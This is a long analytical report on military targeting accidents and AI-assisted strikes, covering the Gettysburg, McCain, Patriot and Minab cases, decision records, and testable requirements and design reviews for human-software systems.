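| McCain, 2017 | Touchscreens made the crew's errors more likely | Captain and chief petty officer convicted; senior officers removed | Mechanical throttles; more training | Confidential statements to Navy safety investigators |
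| Gettysburg, 2024 | Faults in the identification equipment and Link 16 | Unspecified "accountability actions" | $55 million of corrections to Aegis | Redacted passages; who faced which action |
| Minab, 2026 | No official findings published; unnamed officials cite an old record and overreliance on Maven | None announced | Palantir's new data checks in Maven | The Pentagon's full report |

It is unclear whether the Gettysburg's captain was among those sanctioned. The Washington Times writes that he was "relieved of duty after a standard two-year tour". "Relieved of duty" suggests a dismissal, but "a standard two-year tour" suggests a routine handover, for which navies also use the word "relieved". According to the newspaper, the redacted investigation does not show whether the Navy fired him for cause.

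The Navy was much clearer about the captain of the carrier Truman, which hit a merchant vessel in February 2025. It removed him eight days later, citing a loss of confidence in his ability to command. For the whole series of accidents on that deployment, including the shootdown, the Navy said only that it had taken "appropriate accountability actions", according to TWZ. Without names or reasons, an outsider can't tell whether the Navy punished anyone responsible for the equipment.

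Even less is public about Minab. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. In March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to share the truth "when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). On 13 July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The next day, President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

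Target vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, and American doctrine makes it optional. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether it vetted them. If investigators find that it did not, they should examine both the commander who decided against vetting and the people who wrote the doctrine that allowed this.

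### Safety investigations and disciplinary ones

A safety investigation looks for causes so that others can prevent a repeat. In the US armed forces, safety investigators can promise a witness that her statement will stay confidential and that commanders will not use it to punish her. In 1984 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold such statements from equipment companies that an injured pilot had sued.

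A command investigation establishes facts for a commander, who may then discipline people. Criminal investigators gather evidence to prove an offence in court, and a suspect can refuse to answer their questions. The Pentagon's Minab inquiry is a command investigation. Central Command appointed a general from outside its ranks to lead it, which gives him some independence, but Central Command also ordered the inquiry and carried out the strike.

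Mixing these purposes can discourage people from reporting what they know. Suppose an operator silenced an alarm because it had sounded falsely 40 times that week. If the person she would tell can end her career, she may keep quiet. Then nobody repairs the alarm, and the next crew silences it too. To avoid this problem in American civil aviation, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

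Separating safety investigations from disciplinary ones can leave nobody accountable. Safety investigators may learn who skipped a check but have no right to pass on a confession. Disciplinary investigators then need other evidence, often after the people involved have consulted lawyers. In the Tornado case, the British inquiry criticised the procedures and US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed them, but neither held anyone to account for the procedures.

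A reasonable compromise is to protect what witnesses tell safety investigators, but give both safety and disciplinary investigators the physical evidence and computer records. American military investigators already share factual evidence this way. If a log shows that an operator silenced an alarm at 2:14 a.m., a disciplinary board doesn't need her confession, and she can still explain her reasons to the safety investigators in confidence.

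### What a search for the last human error misses

A search for the last human error in the Tornado case ends with the crew who fired. McCarthy's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead uses CAST, a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson that treats an accident as a failure of control across a whole organisation. The analyst works upwards from the equipment and asks what each level of the organisation was supposed to prevent, what its people knew and why their decisions seemed sensible to them.

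McCarthy finds that battalion headquarters deliberately let the battery operate alone while its communications equipment was still in transit, because troops nearby needed protection from missiles. Headquarters could still have used the voice relay to send the crew narrower criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which the crew could have typed in, but it sent none.

The British air base also missed chances to find the jet's identification fault. Ground crew tested only the encrypted Mode 4 before take-off. A missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft did not report the Tornado or log a fault. There is no evidence that the jet answered any identification query during the flight, yet nobody warned its crew. The land and air headquarters had exchanged liaison staff but did not coordinate the jets' approach route with the positions of the batteries.

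These findings lead to remedies that would help any crew. McCarthy recommends an identification check after take-off and at each handover between controllers. He also wants someone other than the ground crew to verify the codes. If the same people load a code and test the equipment with it, they can confirm that the equipment works but not that the code is right.

McCarthy worked from published reports a decade after the accident and interviewed none of the people involved, so some of his explanations are guesses. With hindsight, an analyst can find a missing precaution at almost every level of any organisation, and McCarthy does not estimate which mattered most. CAST is designed not to assign blame, but a CAST analysis identifies who had which duty and what they knew, which a disciplinary investigator could use as a starting point. In this case, the investigator might begin with whoever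 let the battery operate without its data link.

### "No way of knowing" whether AI was used

McCarthy could be fairly specific partly because the Patriot battery had a data recorder. For more recent strikes, it can be unclear whether AI was used at all. When pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Department of War said it was not possible to determine whether AI was used, according to *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026).

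The original statement was narrower. It comes from *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Independent. The investigators asked about one strike in Iraq, on the night of 2–3 February 2024, which killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said later that month that machine learning had helped identify the targets.

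A Central Command spokesperson first told the investigators that a comprehensive internal inquiry had found "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described. This second statement came from one command and concerned one strike, but Airwars presents it as an admission about specific strikes in general.

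The narrower version is still troubling because the military had investigated this death, accepted that it killed al-Rawi by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence. There may be no record of the software's role, or the spokesperson's office may have been unable to get it. The first answer, "no indication", is also weak evidence if nobody looked. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, says they have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

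Outsiders cannot fill this gap by examining the wreckage. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified the missile at Minab as an American Tomahawk from its fragments. Missile fragments carry no trace of the software that recommended the target.

### What investigators need to reconstruct a decision

To reconstruct a decision that involved software, investigators need a record of:

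- the version of the software and of each model, with settings such as the score at which it calls something a threat;
- the input data, where each item came from and the date someone collected it;
- what each person's screen showed, including anything that was one click away;
- the warnings that appeared, who dismissed them and for what reason;
- how long each person had the file open and which images or documents she examined;
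- the recommendations that people rejected or changed;
- who approved the attack, on what authority and at what time.

A log that records only the software's output leaves most of this out. Suppose the only entry for a site reads "naval barracks, recommended 09:14:05, approved 09:14:31". The officer may have dismissed a warning about old data, in which case she is at fault. The warning may never have reached her screen, in which case a designer may be at fault. Or she may have spent an hour on the site the previous day, so that the 26 seconds were only the final click, and the investigator should look at the evidence she studied. The AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members of a congressional human rights commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reports.

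Investigators need to know the software version because they may want to run the system again. If a contractor has updated the model since the attack, or someone has corrected the database, a rerun may produce a harmless answer that nobody saw at the time.

Even a perfect record may not explain why a model gave a particular answer, but investigators can test possible causes by changing the input and running the model again. If they remove a 2013 database entry and the model's label changes from "barracks" to "unknown", they have good evidence that the entry produced the "barracks" label.

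Some of this record-keeping is feasible. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses satellite imagery for the US government. According to Airwars, its then director said in 2025 that the agency uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. If that disclosure stayed attached when an analyst copied the intelligence into a target file, a spokesperson could answer the question about al-Rawi by opening the file.

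### Secrecy, storage and the surveillance of crews

An enemy could exploit a full decision record. If Iran learned which features a model uses to recognise missile launchers, it could disguise its launchers or build decoys. Armed forces therefore have a good reason to classify these records, but classification also keeps the records from victims' families and most courts. Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* points out that the law of war obliges states to suppress violations but does not specify how they must investigate. As a result, the force that carried out an attack largely decides what evidence to collect.

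Independent reviewers with security clearance could examine the full record, and the government could publish a short summary of how old the data was and whether anyone dismissed a warning. At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties disclose any involvement of AI, which current law does not specifically require. An outside body could also receive a digital fingerprint of each log on the day of the attack. The fingerprint would not reveal the log's contents, but the outside body could use it later to check whether anyone had altered the log.

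Screen recordings are easier to store on land than at sea. Recording one screen at one megabit per second takes up about 11 gigabytes a day, so 1,000 screens would produce about 11 terabytes a day. A data centre can handle that, but a ship with a weak satellite link cannot send it ashore. Designers can save most of the space by logging events, such as "opened image 7 at 09:12", and keeping one dated copy of each image. The ship would then need its own protected recorder, and investigators would have to reconstruct the screens from the log.

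Recording also changes how people behave. If supervisors use the logs to rank staff by speed, officers will approve targets faster. If they set a minimum time for each review, officers may leave a file open while they do something else. Crews who know that a microphone is always on may stop voicing doubts, which would remove a safeguard that the Gettysburg's crew needed. Cockpit voice recorders have raised similar objections in civil aviation, and US law bars the NTSB from releasing the audio but lets it publish relevant parts of a transcript. An armed force could similarly allow only investigators to open the logs, and delete them after a fixed period unless someone reports an incident.

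### The inspector general's findings on civilian harm

Even good records are of little use if nobody is assigned to examine them. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better, with 11 objectives and 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the department had not fully met any of the objectives.

The programme made progress until February 2025. By then, seven objectives were mostly complete and four partly complete according to the main text, or six and five according to an appendix. That month, senior officials proposed scaling back or abolishing much of the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the work had largely stopped. The steering committee had last met in December 2024, and many of the specialists had left or moved to other jobs.

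The inspectors found that the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, had not set minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult. The lack of a standard question about software may help explain why the assessments Airwars reviewed did not discuss it. The inspectors also found that the Army had stopped paying for a database of civilian-harm incidents. They describe the database as on track for first use in October 2025, but also report that users who tested it found it unusable, so it might not have been ready on time even with continued funding.

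The report appeared the same day the commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) points out that the military could have used such a database to check those reports.

The inspectors recommended that the Joint Staff help commands with sample guidance and training, and that the Pentagon write a plan to comply with the federal laws on civilian harm. Both recommendations were unresolved when the report came out. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that no plan was needed because the department had appointed the required official and its civilian-protection centre still had full-time staff. The Joint Staff disputed several findings and said that it had tracked and verified the commands' progress. The inspectors said that the Joint Staff gave no new evidence for its objections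 and that policy officials had refused to give inspectors access to the tracking tool.

Readers disagree about whether the report is too mild. It concludes that the department "may not comply" with its own policy, but according to an analysis in Just Security, it shows that the Pentagon is violating both the policy and federal law. The analysis also mentions concerns about the office's independence, since the administration dismissed the previous inspector general. A former chief of harm assessments at the civilian-protection centre called the report a "whitewash". According to The Intercept, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in July that his cuts had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties.

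The inspectors finished gathering evidence in September 2025, five months before the Minab strike, so the report cannot establish whether the cuts contributed to it. It does show that the Pentagon had been warned. Officials from the Joint Staff and the combatant commands told the inspectors that cutting the programme would increase the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. The inspectors sent both offices a draft dated 30 September 2025 for comment, and both had replied by early January 2026.

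## Requirements that make human performance testable

A buyer can reject a display that confuses its crew only if the contract specifies what the crew must be able to do with it. The requirement "the system shall provide situational awareness" leaves this out. A contractor could claim to have met it by showing that every aircraft appears on the screen. A tester who had just watched two operators miss a hostile drone could claim that the system had failed, and the requirement would provide no basis for deciding who was right.

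The wording doesn't specify which operators must be aware, of what, how soon, or how many may fail. It also implies that the equipment alone provides awareness, which also depends on the operator's training, workload and sleep. Words such as "timely" and "user-friendly" are similarly vague. The older *HSI Requirements Guide* lists commonly misunderstood requirement terms, with suggestions for using them better.

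Requirements that compare a system's performance with people's are ambiguous. The Department of Defense, in its February 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, gives the example "detects targets as well as humans". That could mean the best human or the average one, on a typical day or a good one. If ten analysts find between 60 and 95 of 100 hidden vehicles, with an average of 80, software that finds 82 is better than the average analyst and worse than the best. Requiring a fixed number, such as 85 vehicles in a specified set of images, avoids this ambiguity.

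Policy language also needs to be testable. The guidebook advises turning Directive 3000.09's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into "a testable hypothesis". One such hypothesis is that at least 90 per cent of operators will hold fire when the flight schedule contradicts the software's label. A test can prove this false, though it covers only part of what judgement means.

### A worked example: noticing that IFF has failed

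The new watch aboard the Gettysburg did not know that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment was faulty. A navy could write a six-part requirement for that situation. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Notice that the ship's IFF equipment has stopped receiving replies, and report it aloud to the officer in charge |
| Users | Four-person watch teams, chosen by lot from ships' duty rosters, with standard training and no rehearsal |
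| Conditions | Last hour of a night watch, 40 tracks on the screen, two busy voice circuits and a helicopter landing |
| Measure | Seconds from the loss of replies to the spoken report |
| Threshold | At least 90 per cent of teams within 30 seconds, with false reports in no more than 5 per cent of fault-free sessions |
| Test method | A simulator with the ship's own consoles and current software, in which an instructor cuts off the replies without warning |

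The 30 seconds come from the time available to the crew. In the earlier example, a ship's crew had 80 seconds after detecting an approaching aircraft to decide whether to fire. If a team needs 50 seconds to check the flight schedule and call the carrier, it must learn of the fault within the first 30. This allows for the worst case, in which the replies stop just as the aircraft appears.

The 90 per cent requirement is a decision about risk. If IFF fails on 20 nights of flying a year, a 90 per cent success rate leaves about two nights on which the team does not find out in time. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else would stop a mistaken launch. Without the limit on false reports, a team could pass by announcing a fault every few minutes, and the captain would soon learn to ignore the reports.

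The navy also has to decide how many teams to test. Nine successes in ten would be weak evidence that a display meets a 90 per cent threshold, because a display that lets only 70 per cent of teams notice the fault in the long run would still produce nine or ten successes about 15 per cent of the time. To be 90 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of teams would notice the fault, the navy needs to test 22 teams and all of them must succeed. If the true share were exactly 90 per cent, all 22 would succeed only 0.9²², or just under 10 per cent, of the time. If the rules allow one failure, the navy needs to test 38 teams.

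The testers must choose between those rules before the test. If they planned for 22 teams, saw one fail and then added 16 more, a display at exactly 90 per cent would pass about 14 per cent of the time instead of 10. They also can't count the same team twice, since a team that has met the fault once will be watching for it.

A small programme may be unable to find 88 sailors for a trial. If it tested eight teams instead and all eight noticed the fault, it could claim with 80 per cent confidence that at least 80 per cent of teams would notice it. This weaker claim could still be useful, as long as the programme reports it as 80 per cent.

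Cutting off every reply makes the fault fairly easy to notice, but the Gettysburg's faults came and went. A harder test would suppress half the replies at random. It would need a longer time limit, perhaps two minutes, because a team must see several replies go missing before it can tell a fault from one silent aircraft.

The requirement lets the contractor choose the design, which might be a warning light, a spoken alert or an automatic check against the ship's own helicopter. But the contractor does not control the sailors' training or sleep, and could fairly object to being judged on them. The contract therefore also needs to require that the warning appear within five seconds of the fault, which engineers can test without a crew. If the warning appears on time and teams still miss it, the navy should look at the display's layout and its own training.

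### Measuring what crews notice and decide

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has a 2024 framework for testing how people work with AI. It covers 13 concepts, from operators' knowledge of a system's limits to the quality of their training, and combines tests of behaviour with surveys and interviews. In the IFF trial, the behavioural tests might show that four teams missed the fault, and a survey might show that all four trusted the display. Interviews could then reveal that the teams had seen the warning light but thought it referred to the helicopter's transponder, so the designer would know what to fix.

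CDAO wants measures of situational awareness that go beyond operators' self-ratings. An operator who does not know about a fault will probably rate her awareness as good. According to the Department of Defense, CDAO also advises testers not to promise such measures unless they have enough resources.

Mica Endsley developed one of these measures, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). An instructor freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment and blanks the screens. The operators answer questions, and the instructor compares their answers with the simulator's record. "Where is the nearest unidentified aircraft?" tests perception, "Could that aircraft be friendly even though it has not answered?" tests comprehension, and "Which aircraft will be within 20 kilometres in two minutes?" tests projection. If operators get most of the questions about position right but few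 about the future, a line showing each aircraft's predicted path would probably help more than a sharper picture.

Critics object that SAGAT tests memory, since a good operator may look up a figure on the screen when she needs it instead of memorizing it. Testers can avoid this by keeping the screens on and timing her answers, but then the question may draw her attention to something she had missed.

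For faults and threats, testers need both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Imagine that crew A reports 90 per cent of faults but also reports a fault in 30 per cent of fault-free sessions, while crew B's figures are 80 and 5 per cent. Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Crew A's d′ is 1.28 − (−0.52) = 1.80 and crew B's is 0.84 − (−1.64) = 2.48, so crew B is better at telling a fault from normal operation. Under the measure's usual assumptions, crew B would detect about 97 per cent of faults if it had the same false-alarm rate as crew A. A clearer display can raise d′, whereas an order to be more alert may only produce more reports, both correct and false.

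Testers can measure how much operators rely on software's recommendations by planting errors among them, as in the exercise described earlier, and counting how often operators accept correct and wrong advice. The wrong advice has to be about as rare as it would be in service, or operators will become unusually suspicious. At an error rate of 2 per cent, one operator would have to work through 1,000 recommendations to encounter 20 errors. Testers could instead give 20 operators 50 recommendations each, with one error in each set of 50.

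Testing whether operators' trust is calibrated requires comparing it across operating conditions. If a drone detector is right 98 per cent of the time in clear weather and 70 per cent in rain, operators who double-check one label in ten in both are not adjusting to its reliability, even if their average rate of checking seems sensible. CDAO therefore recommends measuring trust across operating conditions and comparing it with the system's performance in each.

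Workload ratings come from questionnaires such as NASA's Task Load Index, in which operators score the mental, physical and time demands of a task, along with their effort, frustration and success. The scores are useful for comparing two displays, but there is no score at which every crew starts to fail. Testers can also add a second task, such as answering radio calls, and treat slower answers as a sign that the operator has little attention to spare.

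A crew can also have too little to do. The Department of Defense warns that human monitoring must remain effective under boredom as well as heavy workload and fatigue. A 20-minute trial full of incidents cannot test the effects of boredom, so testers should introduce some faults in the fourth quiet hour of a watch.

Recovery time runs from the moment a fault begins until the system is safe again. Testers should time noticing, diagnosing and acting separately, and set a limit for slow crews as well as for the average. If nine crews regain steering in 20 seconds and the tenth crew takes 200, the average is 38 seconds, which would meet a 40-second limit despite the slow crew.

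Good results can be due to luck. For example, a test that counted only launches would pass a crew that held fire because nobody heard the order to shoot. No programme can test every situation, and a lucky success is a poor guide to later performance, so the Department of Defense recommends checking whether people and software made their decisions for valid reasons.

A test's result can depend on which crew takes part. CDAO wants testers to evaluate training using representative service members, not engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews. A contractor's demonstration team may have used the display for months. The sailor at the McCain's lee helm had come from a ship with a different console, so a representative sample should include some recent transfers. Choosing teams at random makes it harder for a commander to send only the best ones.

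### A requirement and a test for each failure mechanism

The same method can turn the failures in the earlier cases into requirements. The numbers are again illustrative, and a real programme would derive its own from its deadlines and the harm a failure could do.

| Failure mechanism | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Input health: the Gettysburg's watch did not know its IFF was faulty | 90 per cent of watch teams report a loss of IFF replies within 30 seconds | Cut off the replies without warning during a busy night watch |
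| Data age: the Minab school still had a military label | The software ranks no fixed site for attack unless an analyst has confirmed its use in the past 90 days | Plant 40 expired records, some for sites that have visibly changed, and count how many reach the strike list |
| Trust calibration: a Patriot crew fired on the software's wrong classification | Operators accept at least 90 per cent of correct recommendations and at most 20 per cent of wrong ones, in good and poor conditions | Hide errors at a realistic rate among the recommendations given to many operators |
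| Intervention time: a drone boat started while under tow | 95 per cent of operators stop an unexpected movement within 5 seconds while supervising the maximum number of vehicles | Start one vehicle while the operator is attending to another |
| Mode and authority: the McCain's crew did not know which station had the steering | 95 per cent of bridge teams name the controlling station within 5 seconds and regain the steering within 15 | Transfer the steering without telling the helmsman |
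| Staffing: one operator at the imaginary air base had to watch the list and answer the radio | The smallest crew allowed on shift meets every other limit in the table | Repeat the tests with that crew in the last hour of a 12-hour shift |
| Decision records: Central Command could not establish whether AI contributed to a strike in Iraq | Outside investigators correctly reconstruct 19 of 20 decisions from the stored records within a day | Give them the logs of an exercise and compare their account with a video of it |

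Some of these numbers may be unattainable. If a programme finds out early that most crews cannot stop a vehicle within five seconds, it can add an automatic stop or reduce the number of vehicles per operator. The data-age requirement is different because it sets a rule for software, which should follow it every time. Testing it still requires people because a rushed analyst may confirm a site without looking at the new image.

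Many systems in the table are rule-based, and the Department of Defense treats such programs as ordinary software that needs no special AI tests. That is reasonable for the code, but the crews who use these systems need these trials too.

### What programmes must do and what they may ignore

Few of these tests are required. Pentagon directives and instructions bind the department's officials. An industry or military standard binds a contractor once the contract cites it, but guidebooks are only advisory.

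The basic American requirement is to plan for human-system integration (HSI). DoD Directive 5000.01 requires programmes to begin this planning early, and DoD Instruction 5000.95 (2022) sets the procedures. The Department of War was still quoting the directive on its HSI page in May 2026. *DoD Instruction 5000.88* (2020), which covers engineering, adds "frequent and iterative end user validation" of features and usability, and requires programmes to manage HSI risks throughout a system's life. None of the three documents specifies how many operators may miss a warning, so a programme could plan properly and hold regular sessions with users without setting a limit that its system could fail to meet.

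Directive 3000.09 includes rules on testing autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to a summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that the directive also requires people who use these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

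The Pentagon's 90 days to update the directive ended on 3 September, apparently without a published replacement, so for now programmes have the January 2023 text to work from. The presidential memorandum that ordered the update also requires a review every year, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. A system that takes five years to build may therefore face several versions of the directive. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. If the Pentagon agreed, software like Maven might have to meet the directive's testing rules.

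The February 2025 guidebook was written for programmes that use the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, which made four performance parameters mandatory: force protection, survivability, sustainment and energy. None measured whether operators could understand or control the equipment. In August 2025 the Pentagon ordered an end to that system and gave the individual services more control over their own requirements, including whether to make a human-performance limit mandatory. The guidebook's advice on wording is still sound, but its references to the old paperwork are out of date.

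The military's human-engineering standards are more specific about equipment. Risser and Lacson (2015) list MIL-STD-1472, which gives design criteria, and MIL-STD-46855, which covers the human-engineering work a contractor must do. They cite edition G of MIL-STD-1472, which edition H replaced in 2020, so a contract should name the edition. Design criteria can set a button's size and spacing but cannot ensure that a crew knows what the button does, which was the difficulty with the McCain's red override button.

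The main standard for contractors on HSI as a whole is SAE International's *SAE6906A Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023), which covers design, testing, production, use and disposal. Each obligation is numbered so that a programme can drop the ones it doesn't need. This saves makers of simple equipment from pointless work, but a programme in a hurry could also drop the user trials. Buyers can prevent that by listing the obligations that must stay. Because the standard deals with processes, a contractor could follow every step and still deliver a display that crews misread, so the contract has to set a performance threshold.

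The Pentagon's advice on AI has survived recent changes despite its limited authority. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memoranda that the department issued on 9 January 2026, setting an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. Yet CDAO still listed the HSI framework on its website in July. Programmes can use the framework and the 2025 guidebook, but neither requires them to.

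The Government Accountability Office's survey of ten military AI projects suggests that advice of this kind does not always reach project requirements. In 2021 the Pentagon sent out a memo with six tenets of responsible AI, including verification and monitoring. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, KJZZ reports, though most of the projects had taken at least first steps towards them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo and not a department instruction. The Pentagon division that helps teach them had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, so project teams have few people to ask for help turning a tenet into a measurable requirement.

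Britain's equivalent, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, has more force because British defence organisations must follow its first part, a directive. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024. The directive covers AI from planning to disposal and requires these organisations to assess ethical risks and name senior officers responsible for AI. Like the American directives, though, it imposes general duties and leaves each project to set its own numerical requirements.

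An American programme manager who wants an IFF trial should therefore write it into the contract and specify the threshold, the type of crew and the number of teams. A reference to "applicable HSI guidance" would give her little to enforce.

### Software that changes every week

Developers object that fixed requirements were meant for slow-changing hardware such as ships and tanks, and that a full trial of every version would halt development if software changes weekly. They are right about the time required. A simulator that handles two watch teams a day needs 11 days to test 22 teams, so testing 52 releases a year would take 572 days.

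Most releases do not need a full trial. Engineers can replay recorded scenarios, including one with a failed IFF input, through every new version and automatically check that the warning still appears within five seconds. Crews need to return for testing only when a release changes what they see or do, changes the alarm threshold, or causes the software to make different kinds of error.

That small trial might use three teams. If a new layout has cut the share of teams that notice the fault to 50 per cent, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one of the three will miss it, which would alert the testers to the problem. If the share has fallen only to 85 per cent, the decline will probably go undetected, because there is a 61 per cent chance that all three teams will notice the fault. Small losses can build up over many releases, so the full trial should be repeated every six months,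 regardless of what has changed. Ten small trials of two days each and two full ones would use the simulator for 42 days a year.

Recent policy partly supports this approach. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for repeated evaluation as a system's abilities grow. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that a Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone systems directs the services not to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". The memorandum also directs officials to treat delay as an operational risk and allows temporary approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports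 a correction on 10 November to what appears to be the same document, so programmes should check which text applies.

The memorandum's test of material change is sensible, but its result depends heavily on who interprets it. An engineer might consider moving a warning to a second page cosmetic, even though crews might then miss the warning. A better classifier can also create a new risk if its remaining errors occur where crews have learned not to check. A contract could avoid the dispute by listing the changes that require crews to return to the simulator.

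The Pentagon's instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", in force since 8 September 2026, requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This review can confirm that the code for a warning works, but not that a tired operator would see it. Programmes must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. Testers can use these records to work out which later versions a crew trial still covers.

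Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's plan for a command devoted to autonomous warfare, could make crew trials easier to arrange. According to the National Law Review, the project's office will try out a buying process that brings operators, developers and manufacturers together and emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Operators working beside the developers could try a new display the day it is ready. But they would also know the software better than ordinary crews do, so the programme would still need ordinary crews for its formal trials.

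The developers' objection is strongest against thresholds written before anyone has used the software. Under the guidebook, programmes are expected to trade a shortfall in one measure against a gain in another when the mission can still succeed. In the IFF example, a new version might lengthen the time to notice the fault from 30 seconds to 35, but cut the check from 50 seconds to 40 by putting the flight schedule on the main screen. The total would fall from 80 seconds to 75. The programme should accept that version and raise the 30-second limit, but keep the 80-second limit, because it depends on the speed of the aircraft and the range at which the ship detects it.

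## What design reviews should ask and who accepts the risk

Design reviews are formal meetings at which a programme must show evidence before it moves to the next stage of development. Reviewers usually see plenty of evidence about the equipment, but they also need to ask about the people who will use it. They need to start early, when a design change only requires redrawing a diagram. If a crew trial a month before fielding shows that a display confuses people, the programme may have no time or money left to change it.

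### Five reviews of one targeting aid

Imagine an army is buying a targeting aid for a headquarters. The software will draw on a database of sites and other intelligence to recommend 200 sites a day for attack. Six officers, each working ten hours a day, will check every recommendation against a recent satellite image. Each check will take about 15 minutes.

The system requirements review settles what the aid must do. Reviewers should ask which decisions the officers will make and whether they will have time to make them. The evidence should come from a task analysis timed with officers who do the job now. Checking 200 sites takes 50 hours a day and six officers have 60 hours between them, so the plan works. If the headquarters intends to cut two posts, the remaining four officers will have only 40 hours. The programme should stop until someone restores the posts or lowers the limit to 160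 sites a day.

At the preliminary design review, engineers present the main parts of the system and the connections between them. To check whether officers will have the information they need to disagree with the software, engineers can take several of them through a paper mock-up and trace each item on the screen back to its source. If the database sends each site's label but not the label's date, the programme should not proceed, because an officer could not tell last week's label from one that is thirteen years old. Adding the date at this stage might take a few days, but a year later programmers would have to change finished software at both ends of the connection.

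The critical design review approves the detailed design for building. By then there should be a working prototype, and reviewers should ask whether ordinary officers can do the whole job on it, including rejecting a recommendation. If an officer in a trial rejects a site and it disappears from her screen but stays in the strike file that another team uses, the programme should stop, even if every officer in the trial liked the screens.

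At a test readiness review, reviewers decide whether formal testing can begin. They should read the test plan and ask whether the test could reveal a human failure. If the testers plan to send the officers 60 sites a day, each site will get an hour of an officer's time instead of the 18 minutes it would get on a normal day. Reviewers should delay that test, because good results would reveal little about normal conditions. Tests of Aegis before the Vincennes shootdown had a similar problem. *Machine Failing* reports that the crews being tested could work out the general direction, timing and type of the threats.

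The fielding decision should depend mainly on whether the headquarters receiving the aid resembles the one in the test. Staffing lists and training records will show this. If six trained officers passed the test but the headquarters has four, only two of them trained, the army should delay fielding or limit the aid to the 80 sites a day that two officers can check.

The programme should write down these stop conditions before each meeting. Otherwise, managers under pressure can record a serious problem as an item for later and carry on. Auditors found that the Army did this in earlier stages of Patriot's development, when it thought production had to proceed even though tests had identified major problems.

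### Jeffrey Ding's case for early feedback

*Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argues that accidents are more likely when operators first see software late in its development. Much military software has followed the "waterfall" model, in which a programme writes the requirements, then designs, builds, tests and fields the system. Operators mostly give their views during testing, after developers have made the important choices. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that traced 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage.

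He describes three ways late feedback leads to accidents. One is that developers who rarely meet operators design awkward displays. Matt Jaffe, who had argued for the altitude indicator, said the Aegis engineers sent the Navy a requirements document and then held one meeting of a few hours about it.

Developers may also fail to learn how crews use the equipment. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

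Even when operators report a fault, it may be too late to fix it. John Hawley recalls an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the interface anyway.

Ding contrasts these cases with Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that develops tools in short cycles with frequent user feedback. The Air Force used one of these tools to schedule flights during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the unit consulted users and made several fixes within 12 hours.

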